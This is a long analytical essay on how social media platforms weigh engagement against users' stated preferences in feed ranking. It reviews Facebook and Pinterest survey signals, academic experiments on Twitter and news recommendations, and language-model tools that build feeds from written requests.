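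Facebook's staff proposed changing one part of the formula, "downstream MSI", which promoted a post if the algorithm predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. Early tests showed that reducing this part for civic and health posts also reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. When Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed going further, Zuckerberg was open to a test. But according to her memo of the meeting, he said "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook had introduced MSI two years earlier as a means to well-being, and it now limited which improvements the company would make.

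Facebook relented on political content in August 2021, when it announced that it was gradually putting less emphasis on how likely someone was to comment on or share it. According to an internal document quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, the company went further and stopped using predicted comments and shares to raise such posts in the ranking. Hagey and Horwitz attribute the wider effort to reduce political content to user surveys, but it also followed heavy criticism of Facebook's role in the riot at the US Capitol that January, so the surveys alone may not have been enough to prompt it.

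### Asking whether a post was worth the time

Facebook had meanwhile started surveying users, in spring 2019, about which posts were worth their time. Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin (2019), in *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal*, announced that the answers would help rank links from May, and photographs and videos from August. Other surveys asked people to list their closest friends or to say how important a particular group was to them. Facebook used the answers about friends to learn the signs of a close friendship, such as appearing in the same photographs, checking in at the same places, and continually commenting on the same posts.

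In July 2020 Facebook extended the method to posts people would rather not see, combining surveys with records of what users had hidden or reported. Gupta (2021), in *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking*, then announced that Facebook would test asking users whether a post was inspirational and whether they wanted more or fewer posts about a topic such as cooking or politics. Facebook planned to use the answers about topics in aggregate, so a user who loved politics might see less of it because other people were tired of it. Gupta said Facebook would continue to use many signals, including engagement.

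Neither announcement says how much the answers count in the ranking or reports any effect on use. Facebook told Social Media Today in 2021 that users completed "tens of thousands" of these surveys a day. More than two billion people used the feed daily, so fewer than one in 20,000 of them answered on a given day.

Cunningham and colleagues found two results in leaked documents. In a 15-day test in 2020, ranking political posts partly by predicted "worth your time" answers reduced views of misinformation by 12%. In 2022 Facebook tested a model that predicted dislike, trained on signals such as people pressing the "X" in the corner of a post. Ranking with it raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3% and reduced the prevalence of what the company called viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10%. The second result is useful because the model learned from signals of dislike, and a different kind of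 statement, the ratings, confirmed the improvement. The workshop paper doesn't report either test's effect on visits.

### Posts that users called bad for the world

The best-documented conflict between surveys and visits came in 2020. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that Facebook had asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Users were more likely to call a post bad if it had reached many people. A team trained a model to predict these judgements and moved posts down the feed if the model predicted that users would call them bad.

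The first version made objectionable posts less visible, but people also opened Facebook less often. According to an internal summary, the "results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions". The team then tried a version that demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. It left more of the objectionable posts in people's feeds than the first had, but it did not reduce sessions or time spent, and the company approved it.

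A Facebook spokesman replied that the company never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that the newspaper's informants had no authority over such decisions. His reply does not fully answer the report, because the internal summary gave the drop in sessions as the reason for trying something else. But Roose and colleagues do not give the size of the drop or the length of the trial, so readers cannot tell how much use the company was unwilling to lose.

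The drop in sessions also has more than one explanation. The demoted posts may have kept people coming back even though they would rather not have seen them. But the model may also have demoted posts that people wanted to see, because "bad for the world" is a different judgement from "I don't want to see this". Someone may call a report of a massacre bad for the world because the massacre was, and still want to know about it. If the model demoted such reports, some users had good reason to visit less. Asking the same people whether they wanted to see each post would have helped to separate the two cases.

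In Facebook's two-year experiment with fewer quality terms, the early result had reversed by the end, as happened with YouTube's tabloid videos. A fall in sessions during a short trial is therefore weak evidence of the long-run effect.

Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the "good for the world" question because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues add that a platform can experiment with wording until it finds "an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial intervention". A company that does this has already decided what to demote, so its survey isn't independent support for the decision, even if it measures users' views accurately.

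### Pinterest's surveys and saves

Pinterest presents itself as the alternative to feeds designed to maximise views. According to Social Media Today, it surveys users about their experience. It also worked with UC Berkeley and the Integrity Institute, a group of people who have done trust and safety work at platforms, on a "Field Guide to Non-Engagement Signals". The guide summarises the evidence in the same words as the workshop paper. According to Search Engine Land's *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals*, Pinterest can also prioritise content that matches the body type, hair pattern or skin tone a user has asked for.

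The signal Pinterest advertises most, however, is a behaviour. Pinterest's *A better internet is possible* says the company tunes its system for "explicit signals, not just views alone", and gives saves as an example. Saving takes more thought than watching, but it doesn't show whether a user is glad she spent the evening on pictures of kitchens.

*Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a Pinterest experiment that shows how closely this signal fits the company's interests. Engineers changed the ranking in one part of the app to include a model of whether people return to pins. Saves rose by 0.94%, time in the app by 0.39% and the number of active users by 0.1%. These gains reveal little about Pinterest's surveys. Two Pinterest employees co-wrote the workshop paper, but it attributes no survey result to the company. None of these accounts describes a case where a survey and engagement disagreed,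 so they can't show which Pinterest would follow.

### What platform staff reported in 2024

The one-day workshop brought together 18 people from seven large platforms, three universities and the Integrity Institute, along with former staff of an eighth platform. The organisers had drafted 20 propositions beforehand, and participants spent eight hours revising them and looking for consensus. For each proposition, the resulting paper lists the public evidence separately from what participants reported from unpublished work.

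Much is publicly known about quality signals, such as scores for clickbait or spam. Many participants had found that low-quality items attract more engagement, especially on politics or health, or after a long chain of reshares. Participants also generally believed that using many quality signals raises long-term retention, even if it reduces engagement at first. Facebook's two-year experiment and YouTube's tabloid test support this belief.

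According to the paper, data on what users saw can misrepresent the relationship between quality and engagement. A feed that ranks by both will show a low-quality post only if it is very engaging, and an unengaging post only if its quality is high. Quality and engagement will therefore look negatively correlated among the posts people see, even if they are unrelated across all posts. Participants still thought they had enough evidence that the conflict was real.

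There is less evidence on item-level surveys. Five of the seven platforms said they were using them. One reported that its models' predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with users' actual answers, so they explained only about 4% of the variation. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention but other models did not. The result depended on how the question was worded and whether the company defined retention by views or by sessions.

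The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that asking users what they want to see can further increase retention, but the section on the subject reads, "We do not know of any clear public evidence on this point." A correlation between predicted answers and retention doesn't establish that ranking by those answers will bring more people back, since contented users may both rate videos highly and return more often. Participants had seen private experiments and may have had better evidence than they could publish. But outsiders can't check those experiments, and staff who want their employers to use more surveys have a reason to remember the experiments that were good for business.

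Surveys about the whole platform are even harder to use. Most ranking changes move general satisfaction too little for even a large experiment to detect reliably. Effects on broad outcomes such as well-being are typically below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. A company that insisted on proof of greater well-being before changing its ranking would hardly ever change it. This helps explain why companies fall back on counting sessions and comments when they make these decisions.

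Meta has since published some of the missing evidence on retention. The two-week experiment by Bakhshi and colleagues found slightly more sessions per user, and Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that using the interest survey improved retention but gives no figure. The published gains are small and come from the companies that run the feeds.

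### Do surveys and business interests agree?

One reading of this history is that users' survey answers and the company's interests mostly agree in the long run. People eventually leave a feed they don't value, so a company that follows their answers gives up some engagement now and gets it back later. The other reading is that companies test many survey measures and keep the ones that don't reduce use, so the agreement comes from how they chose the measures.

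The cases in which something is known about the cost look like this:

| Change | What fell | What held up or rose | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube adds watch time (2012) | Views, by 20% | Retention, according to the workshop paper | Kept it |
| YouTube demotes tabloid-style videos | Watch time, by 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time after about three months | Kept it |
| Facebook ranks by MSI (2018) | Time spent | Daily users, mostly | Kept it |
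| Facebook strongly demotes posts "bad for the world" (2020) | Sessions | Quality of the feed, as users judged posts | Replaced it |
| Facebook demotes more of these posts, but weakly (2020) | Neither sessions nor time spent | Sessions and time spent | Adopted it |

Both companies accepted losses in views or viewing time, so they don't protect every kind of engagement. The only change in the table that reduced visits is also the only one the company replaced. With so few cases this could be a coincidence, but Zuckerberg's condition about MSI suggests a similar rule.

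The tabloid test and Facebook's two-year experiment are the best evidence for the first reading. In both, the higher-quality feed did worse at first and better later. But company raters or engineers judged the quality, and what they call low quality may differ from what users would say they don't want. No published experiment has followed a feed ranked by survey answers for as long as these two ran.

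The rest of the evidence could result from companies selecting what to launch and publish, even if survey answers and business metrics don't generally agree. Suppose a company tries ten survey questions in its ranking. Five raise sessions by 0.1%, five lower them by 0.1%, and the company launches and publishes only the first five. Outsiders would then see surveys and retention agree in every case, although they disagreed in half. Workshop participants said that some of their survey models had no link with retention. Bakhshi and colleagues selected their question in the same way, but did so openly. The strong "bad for the world" trial, which became public through a leak, is a rare example of a rejected measure.

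The two 2020 trials also suggest that whether ranking by survey answers hurts the business depends on how much weight the answers get. Visits to Facebook fell when it demoted posts a lot, but not when it demoted them a little. A company that increases the weight of survey answers only until visits begin to fall can truthfully report that listening to users is good for retention. That claim would hold only up to the weight the company chose, and users might have preferred a higher one.

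A longer experiment could help distinguish between the two readings. Facebook could have kept a random group of users on the strong version for two years, as it did when it removed the quality terms. If their sessions had recovered, Facebook would have misjudged its own interests by relying on the short trial. If sessions had stayed low while users continued to rate the feed more highly, Facebook would have had to choose between higher ratings and more visits.

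## Two experiments that chose content by stated preference

University researchers don't depend on visits to a site, so they can choose content purely by what people say they want. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, did this with news articles, which people then read. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, re-sorted tweets from people's own timelines after those people had rated them, so nobody has used the resulting timelines.

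### Two timelines from each Twitter user

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited American adults through a website for paid online tasks. Participants had to use Twitter at least a few times a week and follow at least 50 accounts. The 806 participants could return in each of four waves, and together they gave 1,730 sets of answers. They were younger than American Twitter users overall and more likely to be Democrats.

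Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown at that moment. The extension covered the page while it worked so that participants wouldn't read the tweets early. At the same time, the researchers retrieved the ten latest tweets from accounts the participant followed, using Twitter's servers. They used this chronological timeline as the baseline because it depends only on whom the user has chosen to follow.

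Participants then rated all the tweets from both timelines, mixed together in random order. They judged how angry, sad, anxious or happy each tweet's author was, and how the tweet made them feel. If they considered a tweet political, they also judged which way it leaned, whether it expressed hostility towards the opposing side, and whether it changed their opinion of people on the left and right. The researchers measured stated preference by asking whether, on Twitter, participants wanted "to be shown tweets like" the one they had just read. "Yes" counted as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1.

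The question does not define "like", so someone who enjoys a comedian but is tired of his election jokes could reasonably answer either way.

### Political tweets and all tweets

Milli and colleagues report most effects in standard deviations of participants' averages on the chronological timeline. The tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than those on the chronological timeline. On the original scale, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"), average anger rose from 0.35 to 0.55, so most tweets in either timeline were not angry. Hostility towards a political out-group, the side opposed to the tweet's author, rose by 0.24 standard deviations. Readers felt angrier after seeing the algorithm's choices (by 0.27 standard deviations), but also slightly happier (by 0.12).

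Among political tweets alone, the rise in expressed anger was 0.75 standard deviations. An earlier version of the paper, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, reports that 62% of the political tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological timeline. For hostility towards the other side, the figures were 46% and 38%.

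The difference between political tweets and all tweets matters most for satisfaction. Across all tweets, participants slightly preferred the algorithm's choices to the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. They preferred the chronological timeline only for political tweets, by 0.18. The audit therefore shows that overall, Twitter's algorithm, which greatly increases how much people use Twitter, barely increases how much they say they want what they see.

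Even the political result is modest. On the scale from −1 to 1, political tweets averaged 0.52 in the chronological timeline and 0.47 in the algorithm's, so participants mostly wanted to see the political tweets in both. The estimated effect is equivalent to participants changing their answer from "yes" to "indifferent" for about one political tweet in fifteen. The published averages also imply that only two or three tweets in each set of ten were political.

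Some of the difference may come from who wrote the tweets. Twitter's timeline includes tweets from strangers, whereas the chronological one contains only tweets from accounts the user follows, and people may be more willing to hear about politics from someone they chose. The survey may also have increased the difference, because participants seem to have answered the preference question after rating how angry and hostile the tweet was. Drawing attention to hostility could make people less willing to say they want more of it. Milli and colleagues also had GPT-4 label the tweets and found broadly the same differences in anger and hostility, but those labels don't show what participants wanted.

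### A timeline sorted by the answers

The researchers then pooled each participant's tweets, sorted them by the answers to the preference question, and kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. They call the result the *stated preference timeline*. They describe this part of the work as exploratory because they had not preregistered it (committed to the analysis before collecting the data).

According to the supplement to a preprint that Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) released under the same title, an average of 2.35 tweets appeared in both of a participant's timelines, so the pool held fewer than 18 different tweets on average. The new timeline kept more than half of them. If a woman wants 12 of her 18 tweets, is indifferent to three and doesn't want the other three, her average answer is 0.5, close to the average in the study. Her new timeline consists of ten of the 12 tweets she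 wants, picked at random because her answers don't rank those 12.

Compared with Twitter's own ranking, the new timeline contained less anger and hostility and made readers happier. But half of the pool came from the chronological timeline, which was already calmer, so ten tweets drawn at random from the pool would have scored roughly halfway between Twitter's two timelines, even without any survey answers. The table includes an estimate of that midpoint, which assumes that the tweets common to both timelines were typical. All figures are differences from the chronological timeline, in standard deviations.

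| Outcome | Twitter's ranking | Ten tweets at random (estimate) | Stated preference timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger that authors expressed | +0.47 | +0.24 | +0.11 |
| Anger that readers felt | +0.27 | +0.13 | +0.10 |
| Happiness that readers felt | +0.12 | +0.06 | +0.44 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Readers' opinion of the other side | −0.17 | −0.09 | −0.10 |
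| Readers' wish to see such tweets | +0.06 | +0.03 | +1.11 |

On this estimate, random selection would account for about two-thirds of the fall in expressed anger. The stated preference timeline was still calmer than a random one and made readers much happier, but it did not improve their opinion of the other side. Milli and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between Twitter's ranking and the new timeline in how readers felt about either political side afterwards.

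### Why the timeline favoured the reader's own side

The stated preference timeline was less partisan than Twitter's mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political out-group. In the chronological timeline, 11% of political tweets came from the out-group and 48% came from the reader's own side. Twitter's algorithm raised these shares to 16% and 50%. Of the three timelines, the one sorted by stated preference had the lowest share of out-group tweets and the highest share from the reader's own side.

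The fall in hostility was just as one-sided. Tweets that attack the reader's own side usually come from the other side, so removing the other side's tweets removes those attacks too. Attacks on the other side remained, appearing in 34% of the political tweets in Twitter's ranking and 33% of those in the stated preference timeline. Participants objected to hostility toward themselves or their friends but tolerated it toward their opponents.

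These results are hard to reconcile with Agan and colleagues' view that hurried behaviour explains why Facebook's feed favours friends of the user's own race or religion. In the Twitter audit, ranking by users' slower, more explicit answers produced more favouritism than ranking by engagement. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their political side deliberately, while racial favouritism is more of a reflex. If so, asking people what they want will correct some biases and strengthen others.

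Another explanation is that participants had little to choose from. They may be happy to read a civil argument from the other side, but such arguments may have been rare in the pool, half of which Twitter's algorithm had picked for engagement. A small pool also limits how different two rankings can be. In Kim and colleagues' study of mock news feeds, the feeds that participants designed differed most from the engagement ranking near the top and less further down, because both rankings used the same posts. A platform can draw on millions of tweets, so a full-scale version could be much more varied or much more one-sided.

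### Marking down hostility

Milli and colleagues also tried a version that takes half a point off any tweet expressing hostility towards a political out-group. The penalty only breaks ties between tweets to which the user gave the same answer. A hostile tweet she wants scores 0.5, below a non-hostile tweet she wants but above one to which she is indifferent.

Suppose four of the 12 tweets the woman in the example wants are hostile. A random choice of ten would usually include three or four of them. With the penalty, her timeline contains the eight that aren't hostile and only two that are, and all ten are still tweets she said she wanted.

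In the study, this halved the share of political tweets attacking the reader's opponents, from 33% to 17%. Anger fell slightly below its level with the chronological timeline, and readers had a slightly better opinion of the other side than after reading the chronological tweets. The timeline also no longer overrepresented the reader's own side, and it satisfied participants' stated preferences as well as before.

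This looks like a free improvement, but it depends on how coarse the question was. With three possible answers and a pool full of "yes", there are many ties to break. If participants had rated each tweet out of 100, the penalty would often have had to overrule a real difference in what they wanted, and someone would have had to decide by how much. (Whether designers should pursue such social goals at all is a separate question about whose ideals a feed serves.)

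These results concern ten tweets that participants had already read and rated. Nobody scrolled through the new timeline or came back to it the next day, and people who write tweets had no chance to adapt to it. The effects on readers' feelings come from answers about single tweets, given moments after reading them, and such feelings may fade. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment by Guess and colleagues in which changing people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for up to three months had no significant effect on how they felt about the political parties. They also cite work by Piccardi and colleagues in which moving hostile posts down people's Twitter feeds did not reduce how much they liked and shared. This second result is encouraging for the version with the penalty, though it comes from a different feed.

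### A newer audit of X

The closest thing to a follow-up on the same platform is *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), the source of the finding that X's users tend to reply to posts they dispute. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues collected American users' feeds in September and October 2024. They asked participants how important each of 19 basic values, such as tradition or caring, was to them, rather than asking about individual posts. A language model then labelled the values each post expressed.

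To avoid comparing friends' posts with strangers', the researchers looked only at posts from accounts that participants followed, and checked which of them reached the "For You" feed. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the algorithm promotes values in the same order the user ranks them and −1 if it promotes them in reverse. Posts from followed accounts matched users' values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. For the values that the algorithm promoted, the average was −0.15.

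The mismatch was mostly among Democrats. The correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a preregistered replication, it was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. The audits therefore consistently show that X's algorithm can work against what users say about themselves, but Epstein and colleagues give little reason to think it does so for everyone.

Their evidence on replies is also thinner than the press coverage suggested. Democrats replied to posts that on average conflicted slightly with their values (−0.07), while Republicans replied to posts that on average agreed slightly with theirs (0.06). The data on participants' own behaviour covered 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues say the proposed cycle, in which people reply to objectionable posts and then get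 more of them, still needs a causal test.

A user may also want to see a post that conflicts with their values. A nurse who ranks caring above everything else may want an hour of football in the evening. Epstein's team has built a browser extension that re-ranks feeds by users' stated values, but Epstein warns that it could produce feeds that do little more than echo personal tastes (Stanford University, 2026). Milli and colleagues' results on political tweets give that warning some support.

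### Recommending what people would ideally read

Khambatta and colleagues compared readers' ideal preferences among news articles with their *actual preferences*, meaning what they are drawn to, such as political clickbait.

The researchers first collected training data from 898 people, who looked at 52 social media posts linking to articles. For each post, they answered "How much do you ACTUALLY want to read this article?" and "How much would you IDEALLY want to read this article?" on a 100-point scale. They also rated how likely they would be to read the article now and how likely to save it for later.

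The team set aside ten of the articles as possible recommendations. For each of the ten, they trained one model to predict the actual rating and another to predict the ideal rating. The models were *random forests*, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. Each model used a person's "read now" and "save for later" answers about the other 42 articles as input.

In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants gave those two answers for the 42 articles, and the models predicted their preferences for the ten articles they had not seen. The researchers randomly assigned each person to receive the article with the highest predicted actual rating, the one with the highest predicted ideal rating, or one picked at random. They had preregistered the design and 11 predictions.

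Both recommenders learned from stated preferences rather than clicks. The "actual" one learned from what people said they were drawn to, so the results apply to engagement ranking only as far as people can report their own temptations.

The comparison also favored the ideal recommender. When the researchers simulated recommendations for the people in the training study, the ideal recommender's choices beat the actual recommender's by 14.8 points on ideal ratings, while the actual recommender's choices won by only 4.4 points on actual ratings. A platform with years of clicks could predict what tempts people much better, so the experiment probably understates how much engagement a platform would lose. Khambatta and colleagues also chose the ten articles partly because people's actual and ideal ratings of them diverged, which makes the contrast sharper than in an ordinary feed.

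Their paper recommends steering people towards "their own unique ideals", but the models captured only a little of that uniqueness. In the training data, the personalised choices got an average ideal rating of 68.3, compared with 65.1 if everyone had been given the article with the highest average ideal rating. Personalisation therefore gained 3.2 points for ideal preferences, compared with 6.6 for actual preferences. Either people's ideals are more alike than their tastes, or the models were worse at detecting differences in ideals. In both cases, a feed based on ideal preferences might show many people much the same articles.

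### Fewer clicks and better ratings

Both kinds of recommendation did better than random ones on every measure. To compare the two, the researchers looked at the 2,504 people for whom the recommenders would have picked different articles. The ideal recommender was more likely to pick tips on personal finance, for example, and the actual one was more likely to pick a paternity scandal. The last column below gives the published test statistics converted to approximate standard deviations, assuming equal group sizes. All answers except the choice to read and the payment are on a seven-point scale.

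| Measure | Actual | Ideal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% | |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 | −0.26 |
| Liked reading it | 4.12 | 3.77 | −0.18 |
| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 | +0.37 |
| Felt time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 | +0.20 |
| Thought the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 | +0.32 |
| Would pay per month for the service | $1.84 | $2.19 | +0.10 |
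| Likely to use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 | +0.09 |

Ten of the 11 predictions came true. The exception was that people who read a tempting article were no more likely to say they would read similar ones in future.

Clicks fell from 52% to 40%, a loss of nearly a quarter, though Khambatta and colleagues describe this as "somewhat fewer clicks". The drop is about the size of the fall in views that YouTube accepted in 2012, and far larger than the changes that decide most platform experiments. The choice was also odd, because participants had to read something, and anyone who turned down the recommendation got an article drawn at random from the ten. Sixty per cent of those offered their predicted ideal article chose the random one instead.

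Everyone then read the recommended article, including those who had declined it. This let the researchers compare whole groups instead of self-selected readers, but on a real site people who don't click don't benefit. The effect of this difference can be roughly estimated. If an unread article does nothing and the lowest point on the scale, 1, means no benefit, readers gained an average of 2.20 points in the actual group and 2.91 in the ideal group. Multiplying these gains by the share of each group who chose to read gives 1.14 points per recommendation for actual preferences and 1.16 for ideal ones, so the advantage of ideal preferences almost disappears. On time well spent, the same calculation puts actual preferences ahead, by 1.49 to 1.30.

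This assumes that people who chose the article benefited as much as everyone else, and that those who declined did nothing worthwhile instead, but either assumption could be wrong. Khambatta and colleagues found that the advantages of ideal recommendations were similar for people who had chosen the article and people who hadn't. So ideal recommendations do seem to leave willing readers feeling better off, but fewer people are willing to read the recommended articles.

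The averages also exclude everyone whose actual and ideal recommendations were the same, and for whom switching recommenders would have made no difference. If the three groups were equal in size, these people made up about four in ten of those in the two groups.

### Judging answers by other answers

The recommender trained on what people would "ideally" want to read did best when the researchers asked whether an article had left readers better off. That question is close in meaning to the one used to train it. A man who thinks he ought to read about pensions may say afterwards that an article about them did him good because he believes such articles do people good, even if he learned nothing and handles his money as before. The actual recommender had a similar advantage when people rated their enjoyment, which was closer to what it was trained on.

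The sizes of the effects fit this suspicion. The advantage of ideal recommendations was largest for feeling better off, at 0.37 standard deviations. It was 0.20 for time well spent and about 0.10 for willingness to pay and for using the service again, two questions whose wording has less to do with ideals. Even those answers were hypothetical, since participants didn't pay and couldn't use the service again. The effect on believing that the company had the reader's best interest at heart was 0.32, which fits the pattern less well, though a company can easily look well-meaning by recommending pension advice.

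The result is not circular, because the models learned from one group of people, who judged articles by their posts, and were tested on a different group, who then read the articles. Those readers could have found the worthy articles dull and useless. They did find them duller, but still said they were better off. This suggests that the ideals people state beforehand predict how they will assess the experience afterwards, though that assessment may be wrong.

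In the Twitter audit, readers' wish to see the tweets in the stated preference timeline rose by 1.11 standard deviations, but the researchers had picked the tweets using those same answers, so it could hardly have fallen. The results on anger and hostility are more informative, because a timeline of tweets that readers wanted could have turned out angrier than Twitter's. Milli and colleagues say in the earlier version of their paper that they needed to check this. These results describe only the tweets and readers' immediate feelings, so they don't establish that anyone would be better off with the timeline.

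A fairer test needs a measure that wasn't used to build the feed and doesn't just rephrase the question. In a laboratory, researchers can sometimes calculate one. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, first elicited people's preferences and then had algorithms recommend options to them. When the algorithm served only the user's interest, people chose options with a higher expected value, regardless of what they thought of the recommendations. Researchers can't calculate the expected value of a news article this way, but they could offer participants real money to give up a feed, or let them use both feeds for a month and see which they keep. They could also test whether readers of personal finance articles go on to save more. Each of these measures has its own weakness (people may keep a feed out of habit), but none gives a built-in advantage to the feed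 trained on stated preferences.

### Longer trials

Participants in both studies answered in a single sitting. Nobody appears to have published a replication of Khambatta and colleagues' experiment, or a trial in which people spent months using a feed ranked mainly by their own stated preferences. The platform experiments with predicted survey answers lasted longer and took place in real feeds, but the predictions only adjusted a score that was still based largely on engagement.

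Longer comparisons are possible. Northwestern University (2026) describes one that ran for two months, with weekly surveys about people's experience. But it compared engagement and chronological feeds with one designed to reduce the influence of extreme users, so it didn't test ranking by stated preference.

One obstacle is getting enough answers from users. According to *Compass* (2026), building a feed from stated preferences alone takes considerable effort and gives up the personalisation that engagement data provide. Milli and colleagues' participants spent about half an hour answering questions, though most of these were about other things, and the result was a timeline of ten tweets. Few people would do that every day. A trial lasting months would have to predict most of the answers from behaviour, with the losses that involves, or let people describe what they want once and apply that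 description to all later content.

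## Telling the feed what you want in words

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can apply a user's description of what they want to posts written later. Someone who types "less stressful news this week" gives one instruction instead of rating hundreds of items. The platform still has to work out what they meant, which posts the request covers, how much weight to give it relative to their clicks, and when it expires.

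### How a request becomes a ranking

A request for "less stressful news this week" is ambiguous. The user may want fewer stressful stories and more of everything else, or the same amount of news with gentler stories in it. "This week" could mean how long the request should last or how recent the news should be. A language model will probably take "stressful" to mean wars and disasters, but if the user is looking for a flat, the articles that stress her may be about rents.

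El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Bonsai*, describe a system from Princeton University that shows users how it interprets them. It builds feeds for Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders supply feeds, and it works in four steps:

1. *Planning.* A language model, GPT-4o, turns the request into a list of sources, such as accounts and hashtags, and a list of things to include or limit. The user can edit both lists. For each thing to limit, she chooses between "never show" and "show less often".
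2. *Sourcing.* The system collects up to 100 posts from each source, going back 96 hours, and then looks for new ones every half hour.
3. *Curating.* The model reads each post and scores it from 0 to 10. Strongly preferred posts get 8 or more, posts the request doesn't mention get 3 or 4, and posts to show less often get 1 or 2. The system deletes posts that score 0.
4. *Ranking.* The system orders the remaining posts by relevance, recency and popularity, in proportions that the user picks from four presets.

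The woman's request could lose some of its meaning at every step. The planning settings have no place for "this week", so she would have to remember to delete the instruction. A request for less of something also doesn't give the system other sources to search. If all her sources are newspapers and the week's news is bad, low-scoring posts will fill the feed because there is nothing to rank above them. In curating, the model rates each post without any information about how she will react, so it may not rate a calmly worded notice of redundancies at her employer as stressful. Bonsai doesn't use her own clicks to rank posts, but its popularity score counts everyone else's likes, reposts and replies. If she chooses the preset that favours popular posts, a furious argument can rank higher because other people joined in.

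El Malki and colleagues had seven people compare posts from 14 of the feeds with the instructions behind them. The judges rated 70% of the posts relevant and 16% irrelevant, and thought 7% should have been excluded. They had only the written instructions, so their ratings don't account for anything users wanted but didn't write down.

Having a large model read every post is too slow and expensive for a big platform. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025) offer a cheaper method in *CTRL-Rec*. (Carroll and his co-author Milli also worked on the Twitter audit.) They had a language model judge how well films suited a wide range of invented requests, then trained smaller models to imitate 220,000 of these judgements. The smaller models represent requests and films as lists of numbers and use these to match them, much as X matches users to posts. The films' lists can be computed in advance, so a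 new request requires computing only one new list. The system can also search the whole collection, whereas one that only re-ranks the existing feed is limited to what engagement-based ranking has already selected.

The imitation loses some precision. A request for "movies with inclement weather" returned *The Perfect Storm* and *The Day After Tomorrow*, but also *The Ghost and the Darkness*, which is about man-eating lions. A request for films with a green ogre returned two *Shrek* films, followed by *Kung Fu Panda*, *Jumanji* and *Hook*.

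### How much the request counts

Carroll and colleagues add the request to the usual ranking formula as one more term:

Score = usual score + *w* × (how well the item matches the request)

The weight *w* determines whether the request or the user's behaviour prevails when they conflict. In the earlier example, the taunt about a local election scored 0.224 and the friend's holiday photograph scored 0.157. If the model classifies the taunt as stressful news and gives it a match of 0.1, while the photograph gets 0.9, then a weight of 0.2 puts the photograph ahead by 0.337 to 0.244, as the user wanted.

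By Wednesday, she has replied to a few taunts that reached her anyway, so the system raises its estimate of her chance of replying to this one from 0.06 to 0.10. A reply is worth 5 points, so the taunt gains 0.2 and now outscores the photograph by 0.444 to 0.337. The feed no longer follows her request, although neither the request nor its weight has changed. A weight above about 0.33 would have kept the photograph in front. A rule that removed every post with a match below 0.2 would have kept the taunt out however often she replied.

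Carroll and colleagues expect platforms to set the weight through experiments, as they do for other signals, but note that a platform could let users set it. A company that chooses the weight by its effect on visits may choose a low one, for the same reasons that Facebook only weakly demoted "bad for the world" posts.

The researchers tested the method on 19 users of Letterboxd, a site where people rate films. Each participant spent eight minutes looking for ideal recommendations with filters for genre and decade, and eight minutes with the same filters plus written requests. On seven-point scales, written requests raised participants' ratings of how easily they could express their preferences (from 3.2 to 6.2), their sense of control (4.4 to 5.4), and their satisfaction with the recommendations (4.9 to 5.7). Participants marked 16% of the films as interesting with requests and 14% without,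 a difference that could easily be due to chance. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the requests did not reduce engagement.

That conclusion may not apply to a social feed. Marking a film as interesting while searching for a good film is already close to stating a preference, and the participants had no endless scroll to tempt them. The study also hardly tested a compromise between request and behaviour. The researchers blended a ranking of the films by request with a ranking by predicted engagement, and gave the request ranking a weight of 0.995. If the remaining 0.005 went to engagement, as they seem to mean, one place in the request ranking counted as much as 199 places in the engagement ranking.

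### Two weeks with a feed built to order

El Malki and colleagues recruited 15 Bluesky users, 14 of them academics, who used Bonsai for a median of 11 days in the summer of 2025. Participants built 36 feeds and asked the system to remove or reduce something in 15 of them. One participant wanted to see researchers' papers without their political opinions. Muting 30 keywords on Bluesky had not achieved this, but the Bonsai feed did. Others came across newspapers and accounts they would not otherwise have seen. The study had no comparison group, so the evidence for these gains is what participants said in interviews.

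Getting started took little effort. A participant who had built feeds with rule-based tools said that five minutes with Bonsai produced what would previously have taken hours. Maintaining a feed was harder, and participants differed in how much work they would do. Four put considerable effort into refining their feeds and thought it worthwhile. Five made minimal edits and stopped once the feed was good enough. The other six were disappointed with their first feed and either stopped using it or built a different one that worked better.

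One of those six had asked for posts from people nearby and from accounts followed by people the user already followed. Bonsai had no data on where users lived and could not suggest accounts in that way, but it still produced a feed. Because a feed nearly always has something to show, a user can't easily tell whether the system misinterpreted the request, lacked the information it needed, or found too few suitable posts.

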